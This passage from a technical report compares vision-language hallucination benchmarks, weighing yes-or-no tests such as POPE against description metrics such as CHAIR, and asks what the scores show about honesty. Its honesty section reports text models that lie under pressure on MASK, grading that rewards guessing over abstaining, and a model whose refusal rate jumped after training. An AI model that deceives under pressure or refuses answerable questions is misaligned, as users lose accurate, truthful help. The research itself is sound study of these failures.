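| LLaMA-Adapter-v2 and v2.1 | 68.7 → 68.1 | 42.8 → 42.8 |
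| MiniGPT-4 and MiniGPT-v2 | 75.5 → 75.2 | 44.9 → 46.8 |
| LLaVA-1.3 and LLaVA-1.5 | 76.5 → 66.8 | 45.9 → 48.4 |

Only LLaVA's fall on COCO is large, and it came as LLaVA's POPE F1 rose from 73.0 to 86.1. The median length of its descriptions went from 532 to 509 characters, so longer descriptions don't explain the fall. But on Objects365, which has more categories and which none of these models used in training, no successor did worse than its predecessor, and LLaVA improved by 2.5 points.

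LLaVA-1.5 is the clearest example of better answers alongside worse descriptions, but the pattern holds on COCO and reverses on Objects365. The model ranks ninth of 11 on COCO and second on Objects365. Kaul and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.900 between the two image sets after leaving out one outlier, but their published scores give only about 0.70 for all 11 models.

LLaVA-1.3 said "yes" to absent objects far more often than LLaVA-1.5, so part of LLaVA's gain on POPE may reflect a weaker bias toward "yes". This bias has no direct equivalent in a description, which doesn't answer a yes-or-no question, so removing it can raise a POPE score without changing the captions. Bias doesn't explain the whole gain, because the published precision and recall imply that sensitivity (d′) also rose, from about 1.6 to 2.2.

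#### Results that point the other way

The POPE and CHAIR rankings match much more closely for the five models in the original POPE paper. On the random split, InstructBLIP had the highest F1, followed by MiniGPT-4 and then LLaVA. When Li and colleagues asked for short captions, the same three models had the lowest CHAIRi, in the same order. The rank correlation across all five models is 0.9 with that instruction and 0.7 with the other one. But the bottom three models on POPE are the ones that nearly always answered "yes", so their order there means very little, and InstructBLIP's very short captions gave it an advantage on CHAIR.

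*LongHalQA* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with much longer texts, provides better evidence for agreement. To test descriptions without a judge model, it gives a model an image and an unfinished description or conversation, and the model chooses the next sentence from four options, only one of which is free of hallucinations. To check this method, the researchers had nine models continue 400 of the texts freely and had GPT-4 judge the results.

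| Model | Correct choices | Free continuations judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 61.5% (1st) | 65.8% (1st) |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 56.0% (2nd) | 63.0% (2nd) |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 50.4% (3rd) | 55.3% (4th) |
| MiniCPM-V2 | 46.3% (4th) | 54.0% (5th) |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 43.4% (5th) | 59.5% (3rd) |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 37.6% (6th) | 53.5% (6th) |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 36.6% (7th) | 50.5% (8th) |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 36.1% (8th) | 52.5% (7th) |
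| Fuyu-8B | 23.7% (9th) | 11.5% (9th) |

The rank correlation is about 0.93, and Qiu and colleagues conclude that the multiple-choice task captures how models behave when they write freely. This doesn't show that POPE does too, because the multiple-choice task is much closer to writing. The model starts in the middle of a text and chooses between whole sentences that a model might plausibly have written, whereas a POPE question comes with no preceding description.

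The benchmark also has a yes-or-no task, which asks whether a given text matches the image. Its results allow a more direct comparison, though Qiu and colleagues don't make it. Across the same nine models, yes-or-no accuracy has a rank correlation of about 0.77 with results on the free continuations, much higher than the 0.2 that Kaul and colleagues found for POPE.

One likely reason is that the models compared on LongHalQA vary more in size. Those nine models range from 2 billion to 72 billion parameters, and a much larger model will often do better on both tests. Without the two largest, the correlation falls to about 0.57. All 11 models in the THRONE comparison use language models with about 7 billion parameters, so they differ less in general ability and the details of training matter more. A closed test may therefore separate strong models from weak ones without reliably showing which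 of two similar models writes more accurate descriptions.

Checking a paragraph for errors is evidently quite different from answering a closed question about a single object. In LongHalQA's yes-or-no task, LLaVA-1.5-7B classified 99.9 percent of the whole-image descriptions as matching their images, and GPT-4o classified 97.0 percent that way, but only 36.7 percent did match. Most of the variation in yes-or-no accuracy comes from shorter texts about single objects.

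All three comparisons date from 2023 and 2024, and none includes a model released in 2025 or 2026.

### Asking a model about its own descriptions

A second kind of evidence comes from comparing one model's yes-or-no answers with its descriptions, object by object. Li and colleagues did this to check that POPE answers reflect what a model perceives. They used InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, the two models that gave a reasonable mix of "yes" and "no" answers.

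| | InstructBLIP | MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Objects the model denied | 1,303 | 1,445 |
| Denied objects that its captions mentioned | 0 | 5 |
| Objects its captions mentioned | 664 | 1,034 |
| Mentioned objects that it confirmed | 664 | 961 |

The apparent consistency in the first two rows is partly a result of how rarely captions mention absent objects. In the worked example, a description has a 0.3 percent chance of mentioning any given absent object. At that rate, only four or five of 1,445 absent objects would appear in captions even if the answers and the captions were unrelated. The objects the model denied presumably also include some real ones it failed to recognise, and their absence from the captions is stronger evidence of consistency.

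Asking a model about the objects in its own captions is a better test of whether its answers agree with its descriptions. InstructBLIP confirmed every object it had mentioned, while MiniGPT-4 failed to confirm 73 of 1,034, or 7 percent. It isn't clear how this fits with the count of only five denied objects in the captions. The two counts may come from different sets of questions, or some replies may have contained neither a yes nor a no.

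A model's yes-or-no answers can also match its captions when both are wrong. As measured by CHAIR, about 2.6 percent of the objects in InstructBLIP's short captions were not in the image. If the same rate applies here, about 17 of the 664 objects were not in the image, and the model confirmed all of them.

#### LLaVA-1.5 denies a tenth of what it described

Longer descriptions produce more contradictions between a model's description and its yes-or-no answers. Sun, Atarashi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, had LLaVA-1.5-7B write 500 detailed descriptions. A language model extracted the objects, and LLaVA-1.5 then answered a yes-or-no question about each one, given the same image. In about 10 percent of cases, it answered that an object it had described was absent.

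To see which version was right, Sun and colleagues combined the confidence scores of three object-detection tools into an estimated probability that the object was present:

log(p / (1 − p)) = −1.73 + 2.67 × YOLO-World + 1.61 × Grounding DINO + 2.27 × TagCLIP

The estimated probability that an object is present, p, is about 15 percent when all three tools give a confidence of 0 and about 99 percent when all three give 1. The objects that LLaVA-1.5 denied seeing tended to have low probabilities, so its yes-or-no answer was usually better than its description. Sun and colleagues conclude that yes-or-no benchmarks may underestimate how much a model hallucinates when it writes freely.

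In *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch*, Han, Hao and colleagues (2025) checked by hand models' yes-or-no answers about claims from their own descriptions, using 100 questions per model. When LLaVA-1.5-7B denied a claim, it was right 94 percent of the time for claims that an object was present, 80 percent for claims about attributes and 77 percent for claims about relations.

#### Most invented objects survive the question

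A model can miss most of its errors even when its "no" answers are reliable. In *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) used CHAIR to find the false objects in LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions of 500 COCO images, asked the model about each one, and deleted those it denied. The share of false objects fell from 14.3 to 9.3 percent, and the share of descriptions with at least one fell from 49 to 36 percent.

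Chen and colleagues present this as evidence that the model has an unused ability to check itself, but the same numbers show that this ability is limited. Of every 1,000 objects the model mentioned, 143 were false, and it must have denied about 55 of those to bring the share down to 9.3 percent. It therefore rejected about 39 percent of its own false objects and confirmed the rest.

This is far worse than LLaVA-1.5-7B's result on the adversarial split of POPE, where it accepted only 12 percent of absent objects in Jayakumar and Thilak's tests. The prompts and images differ, and some of the objects that CHAIR marks as false are actually in the images. But even if 9 percent of those objects are real, which is the error rate Kaul and colleagues estimated for CHAIR, the model still confirmed about 58 percent of the false ones.

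The objects a model invents when describing an image include those it rates as most likely to be there, and POPE's counting rules will usually pick other objects. POPE's false-positive rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often a model would answer yes if asked whether the objects it invented were present.

The deletion experiment also makes the method look slightly better than it is, because Chen and colleagues asked only about objects that CHAIR had already marked as false. A model checking its own text would have to ask about every object and would sometimes delete a real one.

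### Why the answers and descriptions differ

The usual explanation is that models rely more on word patterns, or "language priors", in long texts. Sun and colleagues examined 16,000 InstructBLIP captions in which people had marked the errors, and found that most errors came in the later parts. They suggest two reasons. An early mistake can lead to related ones because the model continues from the text it has already written. Models also learn fixed patterns from their training examples. LLaVA-1.5 often opens with "This image features" and begins a later paragraph with "In addition to", which commits it to naming something else even if little is left to describe.

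They also measured the image's influence on each word. After LLaVA-1.5 had written a description, they fed the same text through the model again without the image and compared the probabilities it gave to possible next tokens. For many tokens, the probabilities hardly changed. In their example, the image mattered most at the start of a sentence, and the preceding words mattered more after that. Some of this is unavoidable, because the preceding words are sometimes enough to predict the next one, such as "of" after "in front". The comparison would be more informative if it covered only the names of objects.

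*First Logit Boosting* (2026) proposes a method for reducing hallucinations and, based on the same explanation, tests it mainly on long descriptions instead of closed questions. If the explanation is right, the method has very little to correct in a short yes-or-no answer.

Chen and colleagues argue that the other cause is the question itself, because naming an object makes the model check the image for it, which reduces the influence of the surrounding words. For instance, LLaVA-1.5 described a clock on the wall of a room that had none, but correctly answered "no" when asked whether the image contained a clock. Training may also contribute. Sun and colleagues point out that LLaVA-1.5 was trained on questions with formatted short answers, so POPE-style prompts resemble its training data.

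A yes-or-no question names the object and also removes the long preceding text, so either change could explain a better answer. None of these experiments separates the two causes. Asking the question after the description, in the same conversation, would keep the preceding text and change only the request.

Misperception seems to explain few of the errors in descriptions. Human reviewers for Kaul and colleagues examined 71 false objects in 90 descriptions and judged that 69 were pure inventions and only two were confusions with a similar-looking object. This fits the idea that models add objects because they suit the text. But the influence of a long description can't fully explain the 61 percent of false objects that LLaVA-1.5 confirmed when asked, because the description was no longer in the model's input.

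### Using the contradictions for training

If a model's yes-or-no answers are usually more accurate than its descriptions, a developer can use the answers to improve the descriptions. Han and colleagues do this without human labels. For each image, the model writes three descriptions, a program extracts the objects they mention, and the model answers a question about each object, such as "Is there a knife in the image?" A description with fewer "no" answers is then paired, as the preferred example, with a rejected one that has more. The model trains on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the preferred text relative to the rejected text.

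They built similar pairs from answers to ordinary visual questions. Testing the two kinds of training data separately shows how targeting only closed answers or only descriptions affects both. The table also includes Chen and colleagues' method, OSCAR, which combines the model's self-checks with COCO's labels.

| Training | Yes-or-no score (F1) | False objects in descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, question data only | AMBER: 77.7 → 79.9 | 6.5% → 7.3% |
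| LLaVA-1.5-7B, description data only | AMBER: 77.7 → 83.3 | 6.5% → 2.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, both | AMBER: 77.7 → 85.2 | 6.5% → 2.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, OSCAR | POPE: 86.7 → 87.3 | 11.8% → 2.6% |

In the first row, training on question data improved the yes-or-no answers but raised the share of descriptions with a hallucination from 29.4 to 33.6 percent. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that one ability can improve while the other gets worse. Visual contrastive decoding had a similar effect in some of Yin and colleagues' tests.

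Training on descriptions substantially improved both yes-or-no answers and descriptions. Compared with Han and colleagues' own test of the untrained model, F1 on yes-or-no questions rose from 77.7 to 85.2, and the share of descriptions with a hallucination fell from 29.4 to 10.3 percent. They highlight a larger gain, which uses a starting F1 of 74.7 and a starting hallucination rate of 36.4 percent. Those figures match AMBER's published results.

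Some of the trained model's gain in F1 comes from answering "no" more often, since "no" is AMBER's positive class. On the relation questions, its recall rose from 60.2 to 86.8 percent, but its precision fell from 72.0 to 54.5 percent and its accuracy from 73.9 to 64.5 percent. The method treats every "no" as a sign of a mistake, which may explain these changes.

Counting "no" answers could also reward descriptions that mention fewer objects, but coverage fell only slightly, from 51.4 to 50.2 percent. When Han and colleagues required the preferred description to make at least as many claims as the rejected one, coverage rose to 57.8 percent, but 25.9 percent of descriptions contained a hallucination. That version still beat the original model on both measures, so the method does more than make the model say less.

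The effect was smaller on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 2025 model. F1 on AMBER rose from 86.5 to 89.2, and the share of descriptions with a hallucination fell from 26.6 to 25.2 percent. A stronger model may contradict itself less, which would leave fewer contradictions to learn from.

#### Large changes that POPE barely registers

OSCAR improved LLaVA-1.5-13B's descriptions much more than its POPE score. After three rounds of training, the share of descriptions with a false object fell from 44.8 to 5.4 percent, while F1 on POPE rose by only 0.6 points. When Kaul and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5, its THRONE score also rose, from 66.8 to 84.1, while its POPE F1 barely changed.

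Errors in POPE's labels may hide part of the improvement, since even a perfect observer could score in the high 80s. The caption results also somewhat favour OSCAR, because part of its reward becomes zero if a description mentions any COCO object that isn't among the image's labels, which is nearly the same check that CHAIR performs. But the share of descriptions with a hallucination also fell from 30.3 to 8.0 percent on AMBER, which covers many more kinds of object.

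The labels seem to matter a lot. With one round of training on the 7B model, the self-checks alone lowered the share of descriptions with a false object from 49.0 to 45.6 percent, and the label-based reward alone lowered it to 44.0 percent. Using both lowered it to 32.0 percent. POPE's F1 stayed between 85.9 and 86.1 throughout.

Developers can also try to use better descriptions to improve answers to closed questions. *Beyond Saying Less* (2026) trains a model to write more accurate and informative descriptions. For closed questions, the model first describes the image, then answers using both the image and its description. An accurate description could help, but if the model describes a remote control that isn't there, it may then wrongly answer "yes" when asked whether the image contains one. This method also changes what a yes-or-no benchmark measures, because the model no longer answers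 from the image alone.

### How good each test is as a measurement

Disagreement between two tests could also mean that one of them measures badly. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Measurers*, assessed six sets of hallucination tests with methods that psychologists use to check questionnaires. They ran 20 versions of nine open models on each and calculated four figures:

- Repeat reliability is the correlation between two runs of the same test with different random seeds.
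- Rewording reliability is the correlation between the original test and a version with different wording.
- Content validity is the share of test items with correct labels and clear questions.
- Agreement with people is the correlation between the benchmark's scores and human judgements of the same replies.

| Benchmark | Format | Repeat reliability | Rewording reliability | Content validity | Agreement with people |
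|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | Yes or no | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| AMBER questions | Yes or no | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| AMBER captions | Description | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| OpenCHAIR | Description | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| MMHal-Bench | Open question | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| GAVIE | Open question | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

(GAVIE, like MMHal-Bench, has a language model grade replies to open questions.)

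Closed-ended tests give almost identical results when repeated and agree best with human judgement, but their results are the least consistent when the questions are reworded. Yan and colleagues attribute this to response bias. Qwen-VL-7B, for example, answered 79.1 percent of the original POPE questions correctly and 50.0 percent of the reworded ones. The share of questions it answered "yes" fell from 32.5 to 2.1 percent, so it answered "no" to almost every reworded question.

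The rewording changed the yes-or-no questions more than the caption prompts. The second caption prompt replaced "Describe the image" with the synonymous "Provide a description of the image", while the second yes-or-no question was a negated form with the opposite correct answer. A question such as "Is there no dog in the image?" is awkward even for people, and a model that replies "No, there is no dog" has recognised the scene but chosen the wrong word. The 0.36 figure therefore combines response bias with trouble understanding negation, and it doesn't show that POPE is less stable than a caption test under ordinary changes of wording.

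Captions had a different weakness, because a synonym in the prompt could change their length. InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B's descriptions shrank from an average of 81 words to 11, and its CHAIR score on AMBER fell from 8.5 to 3.1 percent. Otter's descriptions grew from 47 to 63 words, and its score rose from 10.2 to 12.8 percent. On OpenCHAIR, three of the top five models lost their places after the prompt changed.

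#### What the agreement with people covers

Yan and colleagues had people judge a sample of the replies to each benchmark, and POPE's scores had a correlation of 0.96 with those judgements. This means that POPE's program and human readers mostly agree on which models give more false replies to POPE's questions. It doesn't show that they agree on which models write better descriptions, because nobody compared POPE's scores with human judgements of descriptions.

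The 0.88 correlation for AMBER's captions is lower partly because the task is harder, not just because the scoring is worse. AMBER's caption metric checks only for false objects, while the human raters looked for any conflict with the image, including wrong colours and positions. A short answer to one question has far fewer places for such errors.

#### Errors in the main answer and in the explanation

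Even on closed questions, some models gave the right answer and then added an explanation that contradicted the image or the answer itself. For example, a model might correctly say that there is a cup on the table and then add that a cat is drinking from it, when the image shows no cat. POPE would still count this answer as correct because it scores only the "yes" or "no".

Yan and colleagues designed a benchmark, HQH, to catch both kinds of error. It has 4,000 open questions about eight topics, including the existence, number, colour and position of objects. GPT-4o first checks whether the main answer matches the reference answer and then counts any additional claims that contradict the image. In the same quality tests, HQH had a rewording reliability of 0.99 and a correlation of 0.96 with human judgement.

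| Model | Wrong main answers | Extra false claims per reply | Replies with either error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.0% | 0.22 | 37.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 32.0% | 0.25 | 40.0% |
| Qwen-VL-7B | 40.1% | 0.04 | 40.3% |
| GLM-4V-9B | 32.1% | 0.44 | 42.2% |
| MiniCPM-Llama2-v2.5 | 38.0% | 0.35 | 52.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 52.1% | 0.27 | 57.4% |

GLM-4V-9B gave far fewer wrong main answers than Qwen-VL-7B, but a slightly larger share of its full replies contained an error. Qwen-VL-7B rarely added anything to its main answer, so it had few chances to make further mistakes. A benchmark that scores only the main answer would put GLM-4V-9B well ahead, even though the two models' full replies contain errors about equally often.

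Changing the prompt can change how much a model elaborates, without new training. MiniGPT-v2 has a special tag that marks a prompt as a question to answer. With the tag, false claims beyond the main answer fell from 0.68 to 0.04 per reply because the model stopped elaborating, while wrong main answers fell only from 67.5 to 62.2 percent. A yes-or-no score would have missed those extra false claims.

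## What the scores can say about honesty

All of the scores so far come from comparing a model's output with an image. Measuring honesty requires comparing what the model asserts with what it internally takes to be true. A model that faithfully reports a misperception is honest, though its answer is wrong. Stating a guess as fact is not fully honest, even if the guess turns out to be right.

### Honesty, accuracy, calibration and abstention

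Accuracy means that a statement matches the world or, in practice, that an answer matches a benchmark's label. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a calibrated model gives 100 answers with 80 percent confidence, about 80 of them are right. Abstention means replying "I can't tell" instead of yes or no.

*MoHoBench* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) divides honesty into self-knowledge (recognising and admitting one's limits) and self-expression (faithfully conveying what one knows). Abstention belongs mostly to self-knowledge, while this report's definition of honesty is closer to self-expression.

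What a model "takes to be so" is hard to establish. One stand-in is its answer when nothing in the prompt favours a false reply. Another is information that a separate program can read from the model's internal activity. Neither is conclusive, because the answer may be a guess and the internal information may not affect the text the model produces.

The table gives four invented cases, all about the photograph of the dog, which contains no remote control. The last column shows how a yes-or-no benchmark would score the reply to "Is there a remote control in the image?"

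| What happens | Accurate? | Honest? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model mistakes a fold in the couch for a remote control, answers "Yes" and mentions it in its description | No | Yes | Wrong |
| The model has no useful evidence either way and answers "No" | Yes | Not about its uncertainty | Right |
| The model answers "No" but puts a remote control in its description | Only the answer | Depends on what caused the description | Right |
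| The model's internal activity clearly indicates that there is no remote control, but it answers "I can't tell" | It makes no claim about the photograph | No | Wrong |

The guess and the contradiction each earn a point, but the sincere mistake doesn't. The script that scores LLaVA-1.5 would record "I can't tell" as a yes and therefore count it as a hallucination.

Confusing honesty with accuracy is common in tests of text models too. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, argue that many supposed honesty benchmarks measure accuracy "in disguise". On their own benchmark, larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

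### How trustworthiness suites use hallucination scores

Trustworthiness suites combine many tests into a few main scores, such as truthfulness, safety and privacy. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduced one called TrustGen. Its truthfulness tests for text models cover hallucination, honesty and sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of the truth). Its truthfulness tests for vision-language models cover only hallucination, because Huang and colleagues consider the other two "more closely tied to the language component".

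TrustGen's truthfulness figure for vision-language models rests on 400 cases, 200 from HallusionBench and 200 from AutoHallusion, a program that adds or removes objects in images and generates questions about whether an object is there or where it is. Averaging the two accuracies, as TrustGen's scoring rule requires, gives about 65.9 for GPT-4o and 66.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Neither set includes a description task, so these averages don't directly measure how many false objects either model puts in its descriptions. Huang and colleagues also caution that a high trustworthiness score doesn't make a model reliable in every context.

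The reason given for leaving out honesty is doubtful. Zhu and colleagues gave five models questions that couldn't be answered from the images, then added random noise to the images. The models generally refused less often when the images were noisy, so visual input does affect whether a model declines questions it can't answer.

*MultiTrust* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses a broader mix of tasks. Its truthfulness score has two parts, one for errors from a model's own limits and one for errors from misleading inputs. The first part averages four tasks, and yes-or-no questions about objects test one of five skills in one of those tasks. These questions make up 5 percent of the first part's score, so a 10-point improvement on them would raise that score by only half a point. The truthfulness tasks also cover reading text, locating objects, solving maths problems and answering factual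 questions that need no image. Several tasks allow free-form replies, but they ask questions with known answers. The captioning tasks count toward robustness instead.

The object questions cover 50 images and ask about two present and three absent objects for each. Always answering "yes" would score 40 percent, and MiniGPT-4-L2, which had a strong tendency to answer "yes", scored 40.8. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 92.8 percent and GPT-4V 86.0. But when Zhang and colleagues paired factual questions with misleading images, GPT-4V answered 82 percent correctly and LLaVA-1.5-7B only 44 percent. A single truthfulness figure hides this difference. It can also penalise refusals. GPT-4V's text-reading score was lower because its safeguards interfered when it had to read verification codes.

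Across the 21 models in MultiTrust, trustworthiness correlated at 0.60 with general capability. *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), which presents MultiTrust-X, reports 0.69. Both measure capability partly with MME, a benchmark of paired yes-or-no questions, and MultiTrust also takes its questions about scenes from MME. The same kind of question therefore counts toward both capability and truthfulness, which would produce some correlation on its own.

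The usual benchmark categories don't help much in identifying tests of honesty. *A Survey on Multimodal Benchmarks* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) sorts 358 benchmarks by purpose and puts hallucination tests under "trustworthiness and safety". It puts MM-SAP, which tests whether a model abstains when it can't know the answer, under fine-grained perception, although MM-SAP comes closer to measuring honesty than most hallucination tests do.

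### From a good yes-or-no score to honest descriptions

Anyone who infers from a high yes-or-no score that a model's descriptions are honest relies on at least four assumptions:

1. The model can tell which objects are in an image.
2. Its answers express what it takes to be so, including how sure it is.
3. Its descriptions draw on the same information as its answers.
4. It would still report that information if the prompt favoured a false statement.

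If the labels are accurate and the model's answers are extracted correctly, a good score is direct evidence that the model can recognise objects, at least common ones in ordinary photographs. But the model probably infers some correct answers from the rest of the scene, as Lan and colleagues' results with edited images suggest.

#### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

A yes-or-no score doesn't measure a model's confidence. A model that answers "No" with 51 percent confidence gets the same point as one that answers "No" with 99 percent confidence.

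Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that "I don't know" is never the best reply under right-or-wrong grading, whatever the test-taker believes. Abstaining always scores 0, while guessing has some chance of scoring 1. On a yes-or-no question, choosing the more likely answer gives at least a 50% chance of being right.

Suppose two models can each answer 2,700 of POPE's 3,000 questions correctly but can do no better than chance on the other 300. One replies "I can't tell" to those 300 and scores 90 percent if the grader marks abstentions wrong. The other guesses, gets about 150 right and scores about 95 percent. The guessing model ranks higher, although it gave about 150 false answers and the first model gave none.

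Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". None of the ten was an object-hallucination test, but POPE has the same incentive. They propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the prompt. A correct answer then earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

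p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t),

which is above 0 only when p is greater than t. If t is 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points. A model that is 60 percent sure there is no remote control would expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points for answering "No", so it should abstain. For yes-or-no questions, the threshold must be above 0.5 to make any difference, because the likelier answer always has at least a 50 percent chance of being right.

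Testers could ask the same questions at several thresholds and check whether the model makes fewer errors as the penalty rises, a property Kalai and colleagues call behavioral calibration. This would be a useful addition to POPE, which lacks such a test, but it would still measure how well a model estimates its chance of being right, not whether it reports what it takes to be true.

Descriptions give a model more room to express doubt, for example by writing "what may be a remote control". CHAIR only matches words, so it counts the object as claimed despite the hedge. Some newer annotation rules take into account how much the image can support. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026) counts "This is a beach in Thailand" as a hallucination if the beach could be anywhere, but accepts "This is a street in Paris" if the Eiffel Tower is in the background. The first statement could be true,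 so these rules penalise unsupported confidence as well as false statements.

#### The remaining assumptions

The evidence is mixed on whether a model's descriptions draw on the same information as its yes-or-no answers. LLaVA-1.5 contradicted itself on about a tenth of the objects it described, answering "no" when it was then asked whether they were in the image.

POPE can't test the last assumption, because nothing in its prompts favours a false answer. Ren and colleagues found that most of the leading text models they tested did well on truthfulness benchmarks but often lied under pressure. They tested models from early 2025 or before and didn't use images, but the result shows that ordinary accuracy doesn't guarantee honesty when the prompt rewards a falsehood.

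### What a contradiction can mean

If a model describes a remote control and then denies that there is one, it may look as if it knowingly wrote something false. There are several more ordinary explanations:

- The phrase was likely whatever the image showed. *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026) points out that a claim can get a high probability because it is linguistically plausible, even if the image provides little evidence for it.
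- The model inferred the object from others it had already mentioned, such as a couch and a table.
- The question made the model check for something it hadn't checked while writing. It may have had no settled verdict about the remote control until then.
- The description was right and the answer was wrong, perhaps because of a bias toward "no".
- The description and the question used words differently. A model might call a computer monitor a "TV" in a description but deny that the image contains a television.
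- Random sampling produced an unlikely word in one of the replies.

Some of these are easy to test. Repeating both requests several times would show whether the contradiction was due to chance. *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* proposes comparing a claim's probability given the real image to its probability given an image with the relevant information removed. If the two are about equal, the image contributed little to the claim.

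If a model describes a remote control in an image and then correctly answers that there isn't one, the contradiction doesn't necessarily make the description a lie. For it to be a lie, the model's internal state would have to represent the remote control as absent while it was writing the description, and something in its training or the prompt would have to favour the false statement anyway. The studies that found such contradictions didn't test for either condition.

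### The case for closed questions

The best argument for closed questions is that they isolate perception. The tester chooses which claim the model judges, so the length and style of a description can't affect the result. If a model can't tell whether an image contains a remote control, it has no sound visual basis for mentioning one in a caption.

Kalai and colleagues give a formal version of this argument for text. They turn a language model into a classifier that accepts a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. They then prove that

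generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − |V| / |E| − δ,

where |V| is the number of valid texts, |E| is the number of plausible but wrong ones, and δ measures miscalibration. If wrong texts vastly outnumber valid ones and δ is close to 0, a classification error of 10 percent means that at least about 20 percent of what the model generates is wrong.

The bound supports the defence of closed questions in one direction only. Even a classification error of 0 doesn't guarantee accurate writing, because the right-hand side is then zero or negative and the formula allows any amount of generation error. The proof applies to POPE only by analogy, since its classifier uses the probabilities of whole texts rather than the model's replies to questions.

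A bad score on a yes-or-no benchmark can mislead. LLaVA-1.3 did much worse than LLaVA-1.5 on POPE, but its descriptions of COCO images were more precise in tests by Kaul and colleagues.

Yes-or-no questions could also supply half of an honesty test. A neutral question is a reasonable way to find out what a model believes. The other half would check whether the model answers differently when it has a reason to.

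### Tests that come closer to honesty

#### Comparing answers with and without pressure

MASK, a benchmark by Ren and colleagues, has this two-part design. It first elicits what a text model believes, then checks whether the model contradicts that belief under pressure. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), MASK has over 1,500 examples and six kinds of pressure. In one, the model is asked to continue a partial draft that contains falsehoods. In another, the instructions give the model private facts but encourage it to tell the user something else.

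This design separates honesty from accuracy, because a model with a false belief passes if it sticks to that belief. But it doesn't fully separate a willingness to deceive from obedience, since a model that continues a false draft may be treating the request as an ordinary writing task.

MultiTrust includes a similar comparison with images. Zhang and colleagues asked 100 factual questions as text alone, then repeated them with images that suggested a wrong answer and with unrelated images such as random noise. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

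| Model | Text only | Unrelated image | Misleading image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 86 | 83.6 | 82 |
| InternVL-Chat | 69 | 67.4 | 66 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 63 | 55.0 | 44 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 78 | 38.1 | 32 |
| InstructBLIP | 45 | 31.2 | 14 |

Claude 3 Sonnet lost 46 points with misleading images and 40 with unrelated ones, so most of its drop came from the presence of any image. LLaVA-1.5-7B lost 19 points with misleading images and 8 with unrelated ones, which suggests that it responded to the misleading content.

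A model that answers correctly at first and then wrongly after misleading input may have changed its mind instead of stating something it took to be false. A person who sees a convincing but misleading photograph may also give a wrong answer sincerely. PhD, which puts false text before a question about an image, has the same ambiguity. To tell which happened, a tester would need to ask the question again neutrally after the misleading input and see whether the original answer returns.

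#### Questions that the image cannot answer

MoHoBench tests whether models admit that they can't answer. It has 12,158 questions about 2,334 images, most of them from COCO. Some questions need outside knowledge, such as why the elephants in a photograph have gathered by the water. Others are too vague, call for a subjective or philosophical judgement, or assume something false. A false-premise question about the photograph of the dog might be "Why is the cat on the couch asleep?"

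Zhu and colleagues had several models write the questions and kept those that at least three of five strong models tried to answer. They then tested 28 models and used o3-mini, a language model, to decide whether each reply was a refusal. Refusals could be direct or indirect, such as "This is a complex question".

On average, the models refused only 21.3 percent of the time. Llama-3.2-90B-Vision had the highest rate at 55.3 percent, and QVQ-72B-Preview, a model of similar size, had the lowest at 7.4 percent. Model size correlated weakly with refusal (0.46). As with DASH-B, these results overstate how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers selected questions that strong models had failed to refuse.

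The choice of questions also affects what a refusal means. About a third of the questions are subjective or philosophical, such as whether a scene evokes the interconnectedness of all living beings. Most models refused fewer than 5 percent of these, but offering an opinion on one isn't obviously dishonest. The 2,623 false-premise questions are a better test of honesty, since answering one normally means accepting something the image contradicts. Models refused these and the questions that needed outside knowledge more often than the other kinds.

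MoHoBench contains no answerable questions, so a model that refused everything would score 100 percent. POPE's F1 has a similar problem, because it rewards a model for always saying yes. After Zhu and colleagues trained InternVL2.5-8B on examples of honest replies, its refusal rate on MoHoBench rose from 13.1 to 95.7 percent, but the average quality of its reasons for refusing fell from 5.1 to 3.3 out of 10. The weaker explanations suggest that the model hadn't become much better at recognising why a question was unanswerable, even though it refused far more often.

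The model still answered questions, however. Zhu and colleagues had mixed ordinary examples into the training data to make sure it would, and its accuracy on MMMU, the set of college-level questions, fell only from 53.2 to 51.4 percent. A stronger check would mix answerable and unanswerable questions about the same images and report refusals for both.

A model may have a low refusal rate because it does not detect that the cat it was asked about is missing, which is a failure of perception or self-knowledge, or because it detects that there is no cat and answers anyway. Only the second would be dishonest. Asking "Is there a cat in the image?" separately would help distinguish the two causes.

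#### Looking for signs inside the model

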